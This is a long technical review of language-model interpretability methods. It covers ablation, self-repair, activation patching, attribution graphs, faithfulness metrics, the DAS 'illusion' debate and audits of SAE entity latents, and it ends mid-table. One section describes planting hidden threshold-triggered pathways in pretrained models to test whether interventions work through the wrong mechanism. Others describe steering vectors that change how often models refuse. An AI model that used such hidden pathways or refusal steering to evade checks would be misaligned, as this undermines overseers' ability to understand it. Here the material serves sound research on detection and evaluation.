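In the pretrained models, erasure was usually incomplete. Only 4 of 16 runs reached chance before Jiang's limit of 256 directions, so complete erasure might have harmed performance more. Results also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.35 for Pythia's loss on Parity. Because the tasks are artificial and the models are far smaller than the ones people use, the experiments are stronger evidence against single-direction ablation than for any general claim about how much language models rely on the information probes detect.

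### Other content that goes with the concept

Removing 256 directions from a layer with 768 dimensions removes a third of the space, which may hold much besides the concept. On Dyck, removing a random subspace of that size eliminated 0.418 of Pythia's above-chance accuracy. Random directions are also a weak control, because they match the concept directions in number but not in how active they are.

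*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) uses a stricter control. The experiment removed SAE latents associated with learning a task from examples in the prompt. Each control removed an equal number of other latents that were active about as often and as strongly. The experiment also added back the part of the activation that the SAE failed to reconstruct, so that the SAE's errors wouldn't affect the result. Removing the chosen latents reduced accuracy in all 12 combinations of task and SAE design, and the comparison with the controls indicates that the loss was specific to those latents.

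Two methods can also erase the same concept but damage the model's predictions by very different amounts. Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information at every layer of LLaMA 7B. With LEACE, the prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. An older method, which ignores correlations between the entries of an activation, raised it to 3.24. Random erasure left it at 0.69. Using the older method would have greatly exaggerated how much the model relies on part-of-speech information.

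LEACE may also exaggerate how much a model relies on part-of-speech information. Using it to erase that information at every layer of Pythia 6.9B raised the loss from 0.64 to 3.57. Predicting each token only from its overall frequency, ignoring context, gives a loss of 2.66. Losing part-of-speech information alone shouldn't make the model worse than that, so the erasure probably disrupted other computations too.

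Ablation can also improve a score for the wrong reason. *Beyond Accuracy* (Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues, 2026) studied edits meant to help models with mathematics in different languages by suppressing language-related activity in their middle layers. The edits are based on the idea that this activity interferes with reasoning the languages share. The researchers estimated a language subspace from the average activations for eleven languages and projected it out.

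A probe fitted before the projection then identified the language only 24–36% of the time in three of the four models, but retrained probes stayed above 99.7% in every model. Removing high-variance directions, which the team had found without using language labels, disrupted the original probes by a similar amount. A drop in the original probe's score was therefore not evidence that the language information had gone or that the edit had targeted it specifically.

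The averages for the eleven languages can differ along at most ten directions, so removing all ten should have made a linear probe fail on the problems used to find them. But Punglia and colleagues tested the probes on different problems. The averages probably differed in other directions on those problems, which would let the new probes succeed.

They then tested how Qwen2.5-7B's answers changed when they suppressed the language subspace in the middle layers and amplified it in later ones. The most accurate version raised the share of correct answers from 62.8% to 65.8%. But the share of answers in the language of the question fell from 99.8% to 80.6%, and the share both correct and in that language fell from 62.6% to 53.8%. Giving the model worked examples in Chinese had a similar effect, raising accuracy by 3.4 points while nearly eliminating answers in the right language. Much of the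 apparent improvement in reasoning could therefore have come from switching to an easier language. A smaller edit raised the share of answers both correct and in the right language by 1.6 points, but the team chose it from 37 versions using the same test questions.

### When later layers compensate

Later layers may make a concept readable again even if an edit removes it cleanly at one layer. When Elazar and colleagues erased parts of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers were only 6 to 13 points less accurate than usual. Their erasure method, INLP, removes only what a linear probe can read, so later layers could have rebuilt the property from information left in another form. Ablating one site can therefore give a different result from ablating every site.

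Later layers can also compensate for an ablation, reducing its effect on the output. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. The researchers replaced the output of one layer's attention or MLP block with its output from other prompts, then compared two measures. The direct effect is what the block's own output adds to the logit for the model's answer. The total effect is how much ablating the block changes that logit, including through the resulting changes in later layers.

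Ablating a block often changed the logit by less than the block's direct contribution, even though ablation also deprives later layers of their usual input. After the team ablated one attention block, a later one sometimes contributed more to the answer. Some late MLP blocks, which normally lower the logit of the most likely token, lowered it less. In the middle layers, such changes restored about 70% of the lost logit. At that rate, ablating a block that directly adds 2 to the logit would lower the logit by only 0.6.

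McGrath and colleagues call this self-repair, and warn that a small ablation effect doesn't mean a component is unimportant. In their simplest model, a backup contributes nothing while the original component works and takes over when it fails. Ahmad and colleagues argue that nothing has to take over. Suppose one component adds x to a logit and a later one always adds −0.7x. When x = 2, their contributions are 2 and −1.4, for a total of 0.6. Removing the first component makes x zero, so both contributions become zero. The later component's contribution has risen by 1.4, which looks like repair, but the component is still adding −0.7x.

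Partial removal can distinguish these explanations, though complete removal can't. As more is removed, the contribution of a backup that switches on would stay flat until the damage reached some level, whereas a constant opposing force would weaken steadily. Ahmad and colleagues tested this in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, using the task of judging whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for 53–57% of the effect on the gap between the "true" and "false" logits. They varied how much they ablated those neurons and measured the contributions of 81 later directions.

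The contribution changed reliably with the dose for 68 of the 81, and 52 of those opposed the original neurons. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the contributions at two new doses with a median error of 9% of each direction's range. In GPT-2's task of choosing between Mary and John, seven of the ten testable attention heads also followed a line, and all seven opposed the signal.

This is good evidence that much apparent self-repair in these tasks is ordinary opposition, but it doesn't establish their suggestion that all self-repair works this way. They selected the 81 directions partly because the directions' outputs promoted or suppressed words about truth, and the main test used one task and one token. Thirteen directions and three heads did not clearly fit. They also acknowledge that another smooth curve might fit just as well as a line.

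The dispute affects how to interpret a small ablation effect. If a later component always offsets 70% of a signal, it also offsets 70% of the signal's natural variation, and 0.6 is the right estimate of how much the output depends on the signal. If a backup switches on only after damage, natural variation may reach the output in full, and ablation underestimates the dependence.

A large ablation effect does not rule out that a change elsewhere in the model could restore the behaviour. *SAE Interventions are Unreliable* (2026) reports that after an edit suppresses a behaviour by fixing SAE latents at chosen values, the behaviour can return while the latents stay fixed. This differs from a model compensating by itself, because the test searches for further changes to the residual stream that restore the behaviour. The paper calls latents a "causal handle" if editing them changes the behaviour,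 and a "complete intervention bottleneck" only if no permitted change elsewhere could restore it.

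## Tracing: following a direction's effect to the output

Researchers use tracing to look for the attention heads and MLP blocks that carry a direction's effect to the output. Most tracing methods build on one experiment, in which researchers copy an activation from one run of a model into another.

### Activation patching

Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and researchers want to know which components supply the answer. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the standard procedure, which takes three runs:

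1. In the clean run, the model reads the original prompt and the researchers save its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the model reads a similar prompt with a different answer, such as "The Colosseum is in".
3. In the patched run, the model reads the corrupted prompt again, but one component's output takes its value from the clean run.

Everything before the patched component stays as it was in the corrupted run, and everything after it recomputes. If LD is the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Rome", the component's score is

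score = (LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted)

A score of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it closed the whole gap. Repeating this for every head or block shows which ones have the largest effect.

Researchers can also copy a corrupted activation into the clean run, which is the resample ablation of the previous section. The two versions can give different results. When the output depends on the larger of two values, as in the earlier example L = 2·max(h1, h2), corrupting either value in the clean run changes nothing, but restoring either one in the corrupted run fully restores the output. When the output depends on the smaller value, corrupting either one in the clean run fully corrupts the output, but restoring either one in the corrupted run changes nothing.

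The choice of corrupted prompt also affects the result. Some researchers keep the original prompt and add random noise to the embeddings of its key words. Zhang and Nanda compared this with swapping in another subject, using 145 pairs of factual prompts in GPT-2 XL and restoring five neighbouring MLP blocks at a time. The scores peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, but the peak was much less distinct with swapped subjects. Across several versions of the test, the peak with swapped subjects was between a half and a fifth as high as the peak with noise.

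Noise may also break the mechanism under study. When GPT-2 chooses between Mary and John, an early attention head helps by signalling which name appears twice. Under noise, this head scored clearly negative on two of the three metrics, as if it hurt performance. The head reads the noisy embeddings almost directly, and its usual attention pattern had largely disappeared. Zhang and Nanda call their evidence for this explanation tentative, but they recommend swapping words instead of adding noise because the corrupted prompt is then an ordinary sentence.

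They also recommend scoring by logit difference instead of probability, partly because probability can make it hard to detect components that lower the right answer's score. Suppose only two answers are possible and the corrupted run has a logit difference of −2, which gives the right answer a probability of 0.12. A component that adds 2 to the difference raises the probability to 0.50, while one that subtracts 2 lowers it to 0.02. Both components change the logit difference by the same amount, but the first changes the probability by 0.38 and the second by only 0.10. However, logit difference ignores every token except the chosen two.

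Even with these settings, patching one head at a time found only one of the three heads that copy the right name to the output. Zhang and Nanda conclude that finding the rest requires manual inspection and a more precise kind of patching.

### Patching one connection

When researchers replace a component's output, every later component receives the new value. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) describes two narrower edits. Each component receives the sum of all earlier outputs, so researchers can recompute that sum for one later component and leave it unchanged for the others. Edge patching does this for a single connection, while path patching does it along a chain of connections to the output and holds all other routes fixed.

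In the earlier self-repair example, where one component adds x to a logit and a later one adds −0.7x, patching the first component's whole output from x = 0 to x = 2 raises the logit by only 0.6. Edge patching measures the direct and indirect effects separately. Patching only the first component's connection to the output raises the logit by 2, and patching only its connection to the later component lowers it by 1.4.

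The number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, so testing all of them is usually impossible. Researchers start from the components that look important and trace paths backwards or forwards from them.

### Estimating effects with gradients

Patching each connection separately takes one run per connection, and a model can have hundreds of thousands. Attribution patching estimates the effects instead. For a connection from component u to component v, with metric m, the estimate is

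score(u → v) ≈ (u_clean − u_corrupted) · ∂m/∂v

The first factor is how much u's output differs between the two runs. The second is the gradient, the change in the metric per unit change in v's input. One backward pass computes the gradients for every v. By multiplying the two factors, researchers predict how a swap would change the metric if the metric responded linearly, without performing the swap.

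When the response isn't a straight line, the estimate can be badly wrong. In one of the small networks used to explain steering, h1 affected the output only through the term 4·max(0, h1 − 3), so raising h1 from 0 to 5 raised L by 8. The gradient is 0 at h1 = 0, so the estimated effect there is 0. At h1 = 5 the gradient is 4, so the estimate is 20. Integrated gradients averages the gradient over several steps between the two runs. With ten steps (0.5, 1, ..., 5), the gradient is 4 at the four steps above 3 and 0 at the other six. The average is 1.6, and 1.6 × 5 gives the correct effect, 8.

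An attribution graph applies the same idea to learned features on a single prompt. Researchers replace each MLP block with a transcoder, a network that predicts the block's output from its input using a small number of active features. They usually freeze the attention weights and the normalisation at their values on that prompt. A feature's input is then a weighted sum of earlier features' values, and the score of a connection is the earlier feature's value times the weight that links the two. Researchers then delete the weak connections, which leaves a diagram from the input tokens to the output. Because attention is frozen, the graph doesn't show why a head attended to one token rather than another. The transcoders also miss part of what the MLP blocks compute, so researchers need to check the graph by patching features in the original model.

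### Faithfulness

Researchers call the connections that a trace picks out a circuit. To test whether a circuit C accounts for a behaviour, they ablate everything outside it and compute its faithfulness:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m(M) is the metric for the whole model, m(C) is its value when only the circuit works normally, and m(∅) is its value when everything is ablated. The whole model always scores 1, so a score means little without the circuit's size.

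Wang and colleagues used a simpler formula, m(C)/m(M), to evaluate the circuit they proposed for the Mary and John task. If the logit difference is 4 in the whole model and 3 with the circuit alone, this formula gives 75%. The formula with a baseline also gives 75% if ablating everything leaves a difference of 0. If ablating everything leaves a difference of 2, it gives only 50%, because half of the original difference never depended on the ablated parts. How much of the difference remains depends on the replacement values. Averages, for instance, preserve whatever is common to all the examples, so they can leave part of the behaviour intact.

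Miller and colleagues list six choices in a test of this kind:

- how finely to divide the model;
- whether to ablate components, connections or paths;
- what replaces the missing values;
- which tokens to edit;
- whether to destroy the clean signal or restore it;
- whether to edit the circuit or everything else.

In a comparison of seven well-known studies, no two had made the same choices. In the accompanying experiments, faithfulness was highly sensitive to changes that look minor.

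The Mary and John circuit shows how these choices interact. Wang and colleagues described it as a set of connections but tested it by ablating whole attention heads. This leaves every connection between the remaining heads intact, including those outside the circuit, so it tests a larger circuit than the one described. Restoring clean values to a circuit during a corrupted run has a similar weakness, because the clean signal can spread through other connections. Setting everything outside the circuit to corrupted values prevents this. Miller and colleagues conclude that a faithfulness score depends on the test as well as the circuit, and that the ablation partly defines the task the circuit has to perform.

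### Ordinary runs and steered runs

A trace explains the difference between two runs. For example, tracing the difference between an Eiffel Tower prompt and a Colosseum prompt shows how the landmark affects the answer. Researchers can also compare steered and unsteered runs on the same text to see how the steering vector affects the answer, but the model may produce the behaviour differently without steering. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues traced ordinary runs when choosing attention heads for steering.

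Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, traced the effects of vectors that change how often a model refuses, in Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B. They used the steered run in place of the clean run, and the unsteered run on the same text in place of the corrupted one. Wherever the two runs favoured different next tokens, their metric was the logit of the steered choice minus the logit of the unsteered choice. They estimated each connection's effect with integrated gradients, moving from no steering to full steering in ten steps, and averaged the results over whole responses.

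They then kept the most important connections, set the rest to their unsteered values and measured faithfulness. About 10% of the connections after the steering point recovered 85% of the effect: 900 of 8,790 in Gemma, 13,500 of 124,441 in Llama and 16,100 of 195,865 in Qwen. The connections outside these circuits recovered almost none of the effect alone. The prompts used to find the circuits came from the same two test sets as the prompts used to test them, so the circuits may recover somewhat less of the effect on new prompts.

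In Gemma and Llama, Cheng and colleagues compared three steering vectors for the same behaviour, a difference in means and two that they trained in different ways. The cosines between the vectors were only 0.10 to 0.42, but for any two of the circuits traced from them, roughly 90% or more of the smaller circuit's connections were also in the larger. A circuit found with one vector also recovered most of the effect of the others, while random circuits twice the size recovered less than 10%. Some overlap is unsurprising, since all three vectors enter at the same layer and push towards similar responses. Even so, a low cosine between two steering vectors is poor evidence that they work through different mechanisms.

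An attention head's scores determine which tokens it reads, and its value computation determines what it copies from them. When Cheng and colleagues froze all attention scores at their unsteered values, steering performance fell by 8.83% on average (3–15% across models and test sets). Freezing the copied values reduced performance by 64%. The steering vector therefore works mainly by changing what the heads copy.

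Attention scores may still matter when a model refuses without steering. Cheng and colleagues added the vector at every token, so there was little need for attention to move it between positions. In an ordinary run, attention has to carry information about the request from its words to the position where the answer starts. Measuring how much attention scores matter in ordinary runs would require a comparison between ordinary prompts. The study also covered only one behaviour, with one steering layer per model.

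*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces a behaviour that occurs only in steered runs. The researchers added a vector for a concept, such as "bread", at layer 37 of the 62 layers in Gemma3-27B, and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. The paper uses "detection" to mean that the model reports an injection; elsewhere in this reference, the word means that a probe can read a concept. Across 500 concepts, the model reported 39% of injections and never reported one when there was none.

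To find the components responsible, the team replaced the output of each later MLP block with its average from unsteered runs. Replacing the layer 45 block's output had the largest effect, lowering the rate of reports from 39.0% to 24.2%. The layer 45 block was also the only one whose steered output noticeably raised the rate when the team patched it into unsteered runs.

The team then ranked transcoder features by how much each directly added to the logit for "Yes" minus the logit for "No". Many of the 200 features that most favoured "No", called "gates", are most active without an injection and become less active as the injection grows, whether the vector is added or subtracted. Setting the gates back to their unsteered values during an injection lowered the rate of reports from 39.5% to 10.1%. Copying their steered values into unsteered runs raised it to at most 25.1%, so the gates account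 for only part of the behaviour.

The 200 features that most favoured "Yes" had almost no effect in the same tests. Their attribution scores were as striking as the gates' scores, and only the interventions showed a difference between the two groups.

Working backwards from the strongest gate, the team found features in the layers just after the injection that suppress the gate and grow more active as the injection's strength increases. Ablating these features roughly doubled the gate's activity for six example concepts. But there are hundreds of thousands of them, and ablating the highest-ranked ones reduced the model's reports only modestly. An attribution graph for "bread" showed the same route, from the injected vector through these early features to the gate.

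Tracing steered runs suits this question because the behaviour is a response to steering. The results are much weaker evidence about how a model describes states that arise when it processes ordinary text.

### A patch that creates its own route

Makelov and colleagues show that patching can also mislead when both runs are ordinary. The problem arises when researchers patch one direction instead of a whole component. To patch direction v from input A into input B, they compute

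h′ = h_B + (v·h_A − v·h_B)v

This gives the activation for B the value that A has along v, and leaves everything at right angles to v unchanged.

In the three-coordinate model, the direction v = (1, 0, 1)/√2 combines h1, which follows y but has no effect on L, with h3, which can affect L but is always 0. The projection on v is 0 when y = 0 and 0.71 when y = 1, so v detects y perfectly. Patching the projection from y = 1 into y = 0 changes the activation from (0, 0, 0) to (0.5, 0, 0.5). L rises from 0 to 1, half the normal difference in L between y = 0 and y = 1. Projecting v out when y = 1 changes the activation from (1, 1, 0) to (0.5, 1, −0.5), and L falls from 2 to 1.

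The direction has therefore passed the detection, patching and ablation tests, although neither h1 nor h3 carries y to the output. The patch takes the difference in h1 and adds half of it to h3. If the weight on h3 were 4 instead of 2, the patch would reproduce the whole natural contrast.

Makelov and colleagues looked for such directions in GPT-2 with distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching it changes the output as intended. They made a second version of each sentence by swapping the order of the two names at its start, then trained directions so that patching between the two versions would make the model choose the wrong name. They trained one direction in the hidden activations of the layer 8 MLP and another in the residual stream just after that layer.

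| What they patched | Share of the logit difference removed | Answers changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Trained direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Patching the whole MLP moved the logit difference slightly the wrong way, so the MLP as a whole doesn't seem to supply the information. But patching a single direction inside it removed almost half of the difference. The MLP's output matrix maps 3,072 hidden values to 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activation can't affect anything later. Removing the part of the direction that lies in those dimensions eliminated most of the effect, as it would for a direction like (1, 0, 1)/√2. After a similar split, the residual-stream direction kept most of its effect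 (127.5%).

The patch would produce the same numbers if the MLP contained two signals about name order that normally cancel each other and the patch changed only one. Makelov and colleagues consider this unlikely because their argument implies that nearly every MLP between two communicating components contains such a direction. They also show that patching one direction is roughly equivalent to making a small edit to the model's weights. This may explain why researchers can rewrite a fact by editing a layer that doesn't seem to store it.

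### The reply from the developers of DAS

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that these patches reveal real facts about how a network spreads information over many units, and that the check for a disconnected part would reject good directions.

Wu and colleagues use the small network that Makelov and colleagues built, in which the hidden units are (x, 0, x) and the output is 2·h2 + h3. The third unit carries x to the output. The part of its axis that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and Wu and colleagues calculate that patching with this part alone keeps only 20% of the effect.

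That figure comes from using a vector of length 0.45 in a formula that requires length 1. When the vector is rescaled, as in Makelov and colleagues' code, the patch has 100% of the effect and the third unit passes the check. This contradicts Wu and colleagues' claim that rescaling would shrink the effect further.

The example exposes a different problem, because the illusory direction in that network also passes the check. The output is a single weighted sum, so the readable part of every direction that affects it points the same way. In the three-coordinate model, the readable part of (1, 0, 1)/√2 lies along (0, 1, 1), which includes the genuine carrier h2. Patching along (0, 1, 1) raises L by the full 2. The check can separate good directions from bad ones only when later components read many different combinations of the activation, as they do in GPT-2.

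Wu and colleagues' broader point is correct. Activations naturally vary in ways that the next layer ignores, so even a good direction will usually have a disconnected part. The difference in means in the three-coordinate model, (0.71, 0.71, 0), is half inert but still includes the coordinate that carries y. A disconnected part is therefore evidence of an illusion only if the rest of the direction has little effect without it.

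They also dispute the evidence from GPT-2, where the MLP direction changed only 4.2% of answers, which they interpret as a failure to find any relevant structure. They warn that a large fractional change in the logit difference can be trivial. For example, removing about half of the difference might lower the right answer's probability only from 0.505 to 0.5025. But GPT-2 is usually far more confident than that. Removing 46.7% of a typical difference of 3.5 lowers the odds on the right name from about 33 to 1 to about 6 to 1, a substantial effect even though the answer stays the same.

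The two teams agree on where the information is located. When Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment, a direction in the residual stream after layer 8 gave the intended answer 70% of the time, while one in the MLP did so only 4% of the time. Wu and colleagues also make a persuasive criticism of another experiment, on factual recall. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so the training may have found nothing more general than a way to produce one answer.

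### Planting hidden pathways

Neither side could check its interpretation against a known mechanism. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) built one by adding hidden pathways to four pretrained models, from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5-7B. A planted unit switches on only when the activation passes a threshold. None of the study's ordinary prompts reaches that threshold, so the model's answers to those prompts stay the same, but an intervention can push the activation past it. To test whether a successful intervention depended on the pathways, they switched the pathways off and checked whether the answer changed back.

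The tasks were to choose between "is" and "are" and between "he" and "she". Liu and Chen first tested whether patches that succeeded through a planted pathway left the activation unusually far from ordinary ones. For "he" and "she", the distance to the nearest ordinary activation had an AUROC of only 0.21 to 0.46, so these successes were, if anything, closer to ordinary activations than genuine successes were. Liu and Chen suggest that a small change to the activation can trigger a planted pathway, while changing the answer through the model's own mechanism often takes a larger one.

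They therefore developed a test that looks downstream of the patch. For each answer, they record the range of values that every later MLP neuron takes on ordinary prompts, leaving out the most extreme 0.1% at each end. After an intervention, they rerun the model with every later neuron confined to its range for the answer that the intervention produced. The score is

score = (margin after the intervention − margin with neurons confined) / typical margin on ordinary prompts

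where the margin is the logit difference in favour of the new answer, and negative scores count as zero. Suppose a later neuron in the three-coordinate model copied h3. It would always be 0 on ordinary inputs, so confining it would cancel the whole effect of patching (1, 0, 1)/√2. The effect of patching h2 would survive, because all its values are ordinary.

The test works well when a pathway drives neurons outside their usual ranges, with average AUROCs of 0.82 to 1.00 among successful interventions. In one version, a good result is nearly guaranteed because confining the planted units switches them off, and Liu and Chen label the cases by doing almost the same thing. They treat that version as a sanity check.

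A harder version spreads the planted signal over 128 existing neurons and keeps each neuron within its normal range, so that only the combination is abnormal. The AUROC then falls to 0.39–0.70 in the three larger models. A variant that first moves later activations towards similar ordinary ones scores 0.73–0.85 in most of these cases, but only 0.48 for "he" and "she" in Qwen2.5-7B.

The planted pathways also show how easily a trained direction can work through the wrong route. When Liu and Chen trained DAS on models whose pathways drove neurons out of range, the pathways supplied most of the margin in 81–100% of its successes on "he" and "she". On "is" and "are", where GPT-2's own signal is strong, they did so in at most 7% of successes in GPT-2 but up to 76% in Qwen. DAS is trained only to produce the right output, so it uses whichever route is easier. In GPT-2, adding a penalty for unusual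 downstream activity cut the pathways' share on "he" and "she" from at least 98.5% to under 5%, while the success rate fell from 94–98% to 87–89%.

Planted pathways can't show how common natural ones are, so Liu and Chen also applied the test to unmodified models. At most 0.8% of successful patches of the usual kinds relied heavily on neurons outside their ranges. They also trained DAS while barring it from the direction it had originally found and from the activations' main directions of variation. In Pythia-6.9B, none of the 2,232 successes with only one main direction barred relied on such neurons. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of successes on "is" and "are" did, whether one main direction was barred (49 of 154) or four (47 of 155). Liu and Chen call these cases candidates, because confining neurons can itself make later layers compensate.

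The low rates elsewhere don't rule out hidden pathways, because the test can miss them. At the same threshold, it caught 80–94% of successes through planted pathways that drove neurons out of range, but at most 2.6% of successes through planted pathways that kept every neuron in range. It also covers only MLP neurons at the last token, so it would miss a hidden pathway that runs through attention.

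## One feature put through all the tests

Most of the teams described so far tested directions they had found themselves, and few ran every test on the same direction. Che and Li instead audited features that other researchers had published. They mainly studied a pair of SAE latents in Gemma 2 2B, one more active on names familiar to the model and the other on unfamiliar names. Both latents' activations distinguished the two kinds of name, and steering with the second latent had a strong effect on the model.

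### The entity latents

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found these latents using basketball players, films, cities and songs from the Wikidata database. They asked the model for facts about each entity, such as a film's director. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and they discarded the cases in between. They then recorded every latent at the last token of the entity's name and computed a score:

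separation = share of unknown entities on which the latent is active − share of known entities on which it is active

For the known-entity latent, they reversed the subtraction. In each case they chose the latent whose lowest score across the four entity types was highest, so it had to work for all four. They also excluded latents active on more than 2% of ordinary tokens, so the choice depended only on detection.

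The steering experiments used the chat-trained version of Gemma. Ferrando and colleagues added the unknown-entity latent's decoder direction at the last token of the name and at the tokens that close the user's message. The added vector was about twice as long as the activation. The model then declined to answer nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities. Steering with the known-entity latent made the model decline slightly less often, and in one example it invented facts about a basketball player who doesn't exist. Steering with the unknown-entity latent also reduced attention to the name in later heads, including those that normally retrieve facts about it.

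Ferrando and colleagues concluded that the model uses directions like these to recognise entities, and that chat training had repurposed them for declining questions. Besides steering, they changed the model's weights so that no component could write along the unknown-entity direction, and the model then declined far fewer questions. They used random latents as a control for steering, but not for the change to the weights.

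### Copying values that occur naturally

A vector twice as long as the activation tests the model's sensitivity far outside the latent's natural range. To measure contribution instead, Che and Li set features only to values observed on real inputs. They compare inputs in pairs. The target input, c1, is one on which the behaviour is more common, such as a question about an unknown film. The comparison input, c0, is the same kind of question about a known film. The feature's values on the two inputs are Z1 and Z0, and Y(c, z) is the average behaviour when the model reads c with the feature set to z. The natural contrast is the difference between the two unedited inputs:

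Δ = Y(c1, Z1) − Y(c0, Z0)

Installation copies the target's value into the comparison input, and removal copies the comparison's value into the target:

installation = [Y(c0, Z1) − Y(c0, Z0)] / Δ

removal = [Y(c1, Z1) − Y(c1, Z0)] / Δ

These are the two versions of activation patching from the previous section, applied to the value of one feature. In one of Che and Li's experiments, Llama 3.1 8B gave no real answer to 120 of 400 questions about known entities and 299 of 400 about unknown ones. Installing the values from the unknown entities raised the count for known entities to 280, so installation was (280 − 120)/(299 − 120) = 0.89. Removing them lowered the count for unknown entities only to 287, so removal was (299 − 287)/179 = 0.07.

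Downstream rescue begins with an edit at an earlier layer that changes both the feature and the behaviour. The researchers leave that edit in place, restore the feature to Z1 at a later layer, and measure how much of the behaviour returns:

rescue = (Y after restoring − Y after the early edit) / (Y unedited − Y after the early edit)

In the Llama experiment, the early edit lowered the number of unanswered questions from 299 to 249. Restoring the feature raised it to 262, so the rescue was 13/50 = 0.26.

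Installation measures sufficiency, while removal and rescue measure use. Che and Li report the larger of removal and rescue as the strength of use, because either one can miss a real dependence. Dividing by the natural contrast is a stricter test than checking whether an edit has any effect. In the three-coordinate model, installation and removal are both 1 for h2 and both 0 for h3, which has the same value on every input.

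### The unknown-entity latent

Che and Li first reproduced the published findings. On 800 held-out entities, the unknown-entity latent had an AUROC of 0.745 and the known-entity latent 0.874. They then measured abstention, counting any response in which the model gave no real answer because it claimed ignorance or inability, declined, or rejected the question's premise. Steering with the unknown-entity latent raised abstention on questions about unknown entities from 33% to 79%.

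A language model labelled the responses without being told which were steered. Its accuracy against human labels was 0.94, the average of its accuracy on abstentions and on other responses. Ferrando and colleagues instead searched for stock phrases. Their method would have given an abstention rate of 92% with steering in the new experiment, so some of the difference between 79% and the original figure of nearly 100% comes from the scoring.

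Next, Che and Li set the latent to a fixed value only at the last token of the name. On unedited questions, its median value there was 4.8 and its maximum was 31.7. They tried a high but natural value, near the 95th percentile, and the much higher value that the published steering produces at that token.

| Edit | Latent's value at the name | Tokens edited | Abstention before and after | Change in points |
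|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published steering | about 118 | Name to end of prompt | 33.0% → 79.0% | +46.0 |
| High value | about 117 | Last token of name | 37.0% → 49.0% | +12.0 |
| Natural value | about 15.5 | Last token of name | 37.0% → 38.5% | +1.5 |

The 95% interval for the natural value runs from −1.2 to 4.2 points, so the true effect could be zero. The published steering experiment used a different sample of 400 questions from the same pool, which explains the different starting rates.

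Most of the fall in the effect from 46 points to 1.5 comes from editing fewer tokens, not from using a realistic value. The high value matches the published steering at the last token of the name, but setting it at that token alone raises abstention by only 12 points. Lowering it to a natural value reduces the effect by the remaining 10.5 points. Che and Li report no test that sets natural values at all the tokens the published steering edits, so the small effect applies only to editing a single token.

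The latent may have a weak effect that is noticeable only after a very large edit. The natural edit moved the latent about a tenth as far from its median as the high edit did. If the effect were proportional to that distance, the natural edit would raise abstention by 1.1 points, well inside the measured interval. So the results also don't show that large values activate a pathway that smaller ones don't, although Che and Li raise this possibility and say that behaviour increases only beyond the natural range.

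To test installation and removal, Che and Li matched 148 unknown entities with known ones. Gemma abstained on 58% of the questions about the unknown entities and 30% of those about the known ones. Installing the unknown-entity latent's value transferred 0.12 of this contrast, and removing it eliminated 0.07. Both intervals include zero, but they are wide because there were so few pairs. The interval for installation extends to 0.34, so this experiment alone can't rule out that the latent carries a third of the contrast.

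Combining it with the previous experiment makes that less likely. The latent's value differed by only 4.6 on average between the paired questions. If its effect is roughly proportional, a change that size would alter abstention by about half a point, or 0.02 of the contrast.

Another experiment on Gemma 2 2B suggests that features chosen for detection often have little influence on what the model does. Galeone and colleagues ablated the 500 neurons at layer 15 that best distinguished invented entities from real ones, and the model's behaviour didn't change.

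### One entity under two names

A separate test of the known-entity latent varied the name used in a question. For example, a question can call a video game by its common name, "Battlefield Play4Free", or by a rarer one, "BFP4F". The common name makes the model more likely to answer correctly and also makes the latent more active. If the latent were responsible for the gain in accuracy, copying its value from the common-name question into the rare-name question should recover that gain.

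Che and Li tried this on 500 pairs of questions:

| Change to the rare-name question | Change in accuracy, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Use the common name instead | +11.2 | 7.6 to 14.8 |
| Copy the whole activation at the name's last token | +10.6 | 7.2 to 14.0 |
| Copy only the known-entity latent's value | −0.2 | −2.0 to 1.6 |

Copying the whole activation is an essential control because it shows that the chosen layer and token carry the information, so a poor choice of site can't explain the latent's failure. The interval for the latent is also much narrower than those for installation and removal.

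However, the whole activation contains much more than a signal that the name is familiar. It may include the game's identity and some facts about it, which the model needs to name the genre. A latent that only triggered a lookup of the entity by later heads could be important and still fail this test, because the activation for "BFP4F" may hold too little for those heads to retrieve. The test rules out the latent as the source of the extra accuracy, but it is weaker evidence about whether the latent affects the decision to abstain.

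### Directions and grammar features

A weak result for a latent could mean that the SAE split the concept badly, or that the model doesn't use the concept at that point. To tell these apart, Che and Li computed the difference in means between unknown and known entities in Gemma and in Llama, then tested each direction at the last token of the name in layer 15. For rescue, they made the early edit at layer 8 in Gemma and layer 12 in Llama, setting the activation's projection to its average for known entities.

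Che and Li also wanted to test a feature set that might pass. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) had studied how Pythia-70M, a six-layer model, chooses between verb forms such as "is" and "are". They estimated each SAE feature's indirect effect on that choice, using sentences that differed only in whether the subject was singular or plural, and kept the features with the largest effects. Che and Li tested 147 of the features that Marks and colleagues had annotated, as one set. They wrote new test sentences because the original ones reused the nouns from the training sentences.

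The table gives each result with its 95% interval.

| Feature | Installation | Removal | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
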